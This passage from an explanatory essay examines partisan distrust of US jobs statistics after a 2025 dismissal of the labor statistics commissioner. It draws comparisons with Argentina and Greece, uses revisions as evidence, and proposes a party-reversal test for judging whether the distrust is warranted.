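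This pair of forecasts could show what kind of doubt people have. Someone who expects the Bureau to inflate its first estimate should predict a high number followed by a lower one. Someone who only thinks the survey has become less accurate should be less confident in both forecasts but has no reason to expect errors in a particular direction. Liang also planned to ask how likely the Federal Reserve would be to cut interest rates, and how likely stocks would be to rise, after a surprisingly good or bad report. People who think investors and officials have stopped believing the Bureau should expect a smaller reaction.

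The registry listed no results as of April 2026. Even when they appear, they may be of little use for understanding partisanship, because everyone in the main group reads about the same Republican president. The comparison group of 40 is also so small that only a large difference between the groups would be clear.

### When a government did change the figures

McEntarfer has compared her dismissal to events in Argentina and Greece. In Argentina, according to the Cato Institute, President Néstor Kirchner removed a prominent statistician in the 2000s for reporting high inflation, when his wife, Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, was about to run to succeed him. The loyalist who took over reported the lower inflation that Kirchner wanted, and Fernández de Kirchner won easily. Soon afterward, private economists put inflation at 25 percent. Argentina took about a decade to begin producing reliable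 inflation figures again.

The Greek government falsified its budget deficit figures in the same decade, and the European Union's statistical agency had to step in. Even after the falsification had ended, Greek authorities prosecuted the chief statistician who had corrected the figures.

Argentines had reasons to distrust the official inflation rate whatever their party. The government had removed a statistician over a figure it disliked, the next figures suited the government, and outside estimates were far higher. Shoppers could compare the official rate with the prices they paid. So far, only the dismissal has a clear parallel in the United States.

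People can't count a country's jobs themselves, but the tax records provide a check. If the Bureau had inflated its monthly estimates after August 2025, the next benchmark revision should have removed many jobs. Dean Baker (2026) reports in *Jobs Revisions Show Small Loss, Manufacturing Among Big Losers* that the preliminary revision for the year to March 2026 was only 79,000 jobs, compared with 898,000 the year before. This would not convince someone who thinks the Bureau falsifies everything, since the Bureau also compiles the tax records. But the records come from employers and state governments, so falsifying them too would take a much larger conspiracy.

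People can learn even from a figure they know to be false. Suppose they believe that their government always reports inflation 15 points too low. When the official rate is 10 percent, they will think the true rate is 25, and if the official rate rises to 12, they will raise their estimate to 27. This works only while the distortion is steady. If the government changes its method whenever it needs a better number, people can no longer use the official rate to estimate the true one.

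### A test for justified distrust

People can check their own distrust by imagining the same act by a president of a different party. Hours after a weak jobs report, for example, a Democratic president might fire a commissioner whom a Republican had appointed, offer no evidence that the figures are false, and then nominate a critic of the Bureau from a left-wing think tank. A Democrat who lost trust in the figures after August 2025 should lose about as much in this case. A Republican who thought Trump's reasons were good enough should accept the same reasons from a Democratic president.

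Past revisions provide real cases for this test. Econbrowser's *What Other BLS Commissioners Should've Been Fired But Weren't* (2025) compares the revisions for May and June 2025 with earlier ones as a share of total employment. By that standard, six previous commissioners should also have been fired, including Beach, whom Trump kept. People who saw the 2025 revisions as proof of incompetence should have been critical of those commissioners too, and of the Bureau when it announced large revisions in August 2026.

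The other half of the test is whether trust responds to safeguards or only to who governs. Groshen's trust seems to depend at least partly on appointments and rules. Her opinion changed while Trump remained president. She told Mutikani that Matsumoto worried her much less than Antoni had, because Matsumoto came from inside the Bureau and had not published political work. She still feared that the administration would remove job protections from the Bureau's statisticians, making them easier to replace with loyalists.

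A person who still distrusts the statistics after every new safeguard, but stops the day their party takes office, is more likely to be reacting to the president than to the agency. Some change can still be reasonable, because a president who has fired a statistician over an unfavorable number gives people more cause for concern than one who has not. But a new president cannot change how honestly the Bureau produced figures it has already published, so if someone's opinion of last year's unemployment rate improves after an inauguration, the reason is probably political.

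It helps to decide in advance what would count as interference. Matsumoto's promise makes this easier, because anyone can see whether the Bureau changes a method without announcing it and publishing the research. A skeptic who treats the promise as evidence would name such a change as the warning sign and trust the figures somewhat more each year that it doesn't happen. If skeptics keep finding new warning signs whenever the old ones fail to appear, they probably made up their minds before looking at the evidence.

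People may not know how they would react if the parties were reversed. A researcher could find out by describing a dismissal in an unfamiliar state or country and randomly varying the governing party. Even then, a difference in reactions could come from prior beliefs. A Republican may sincerely think that most government statisticians are Democrats who want to harm a Republican president.

Someone who believes that the Bureau skewed its figures to help Biden should be able to say what evidence would weaken that belief. The Bureau's decision to revise job growth under Biden down by 818,000 shortly before an election should count as such evidence. A Democrat who believes that Trump's appointee is inflating the figures should also be able to explain why the Bureau reported a loss of jobs in November 2026.
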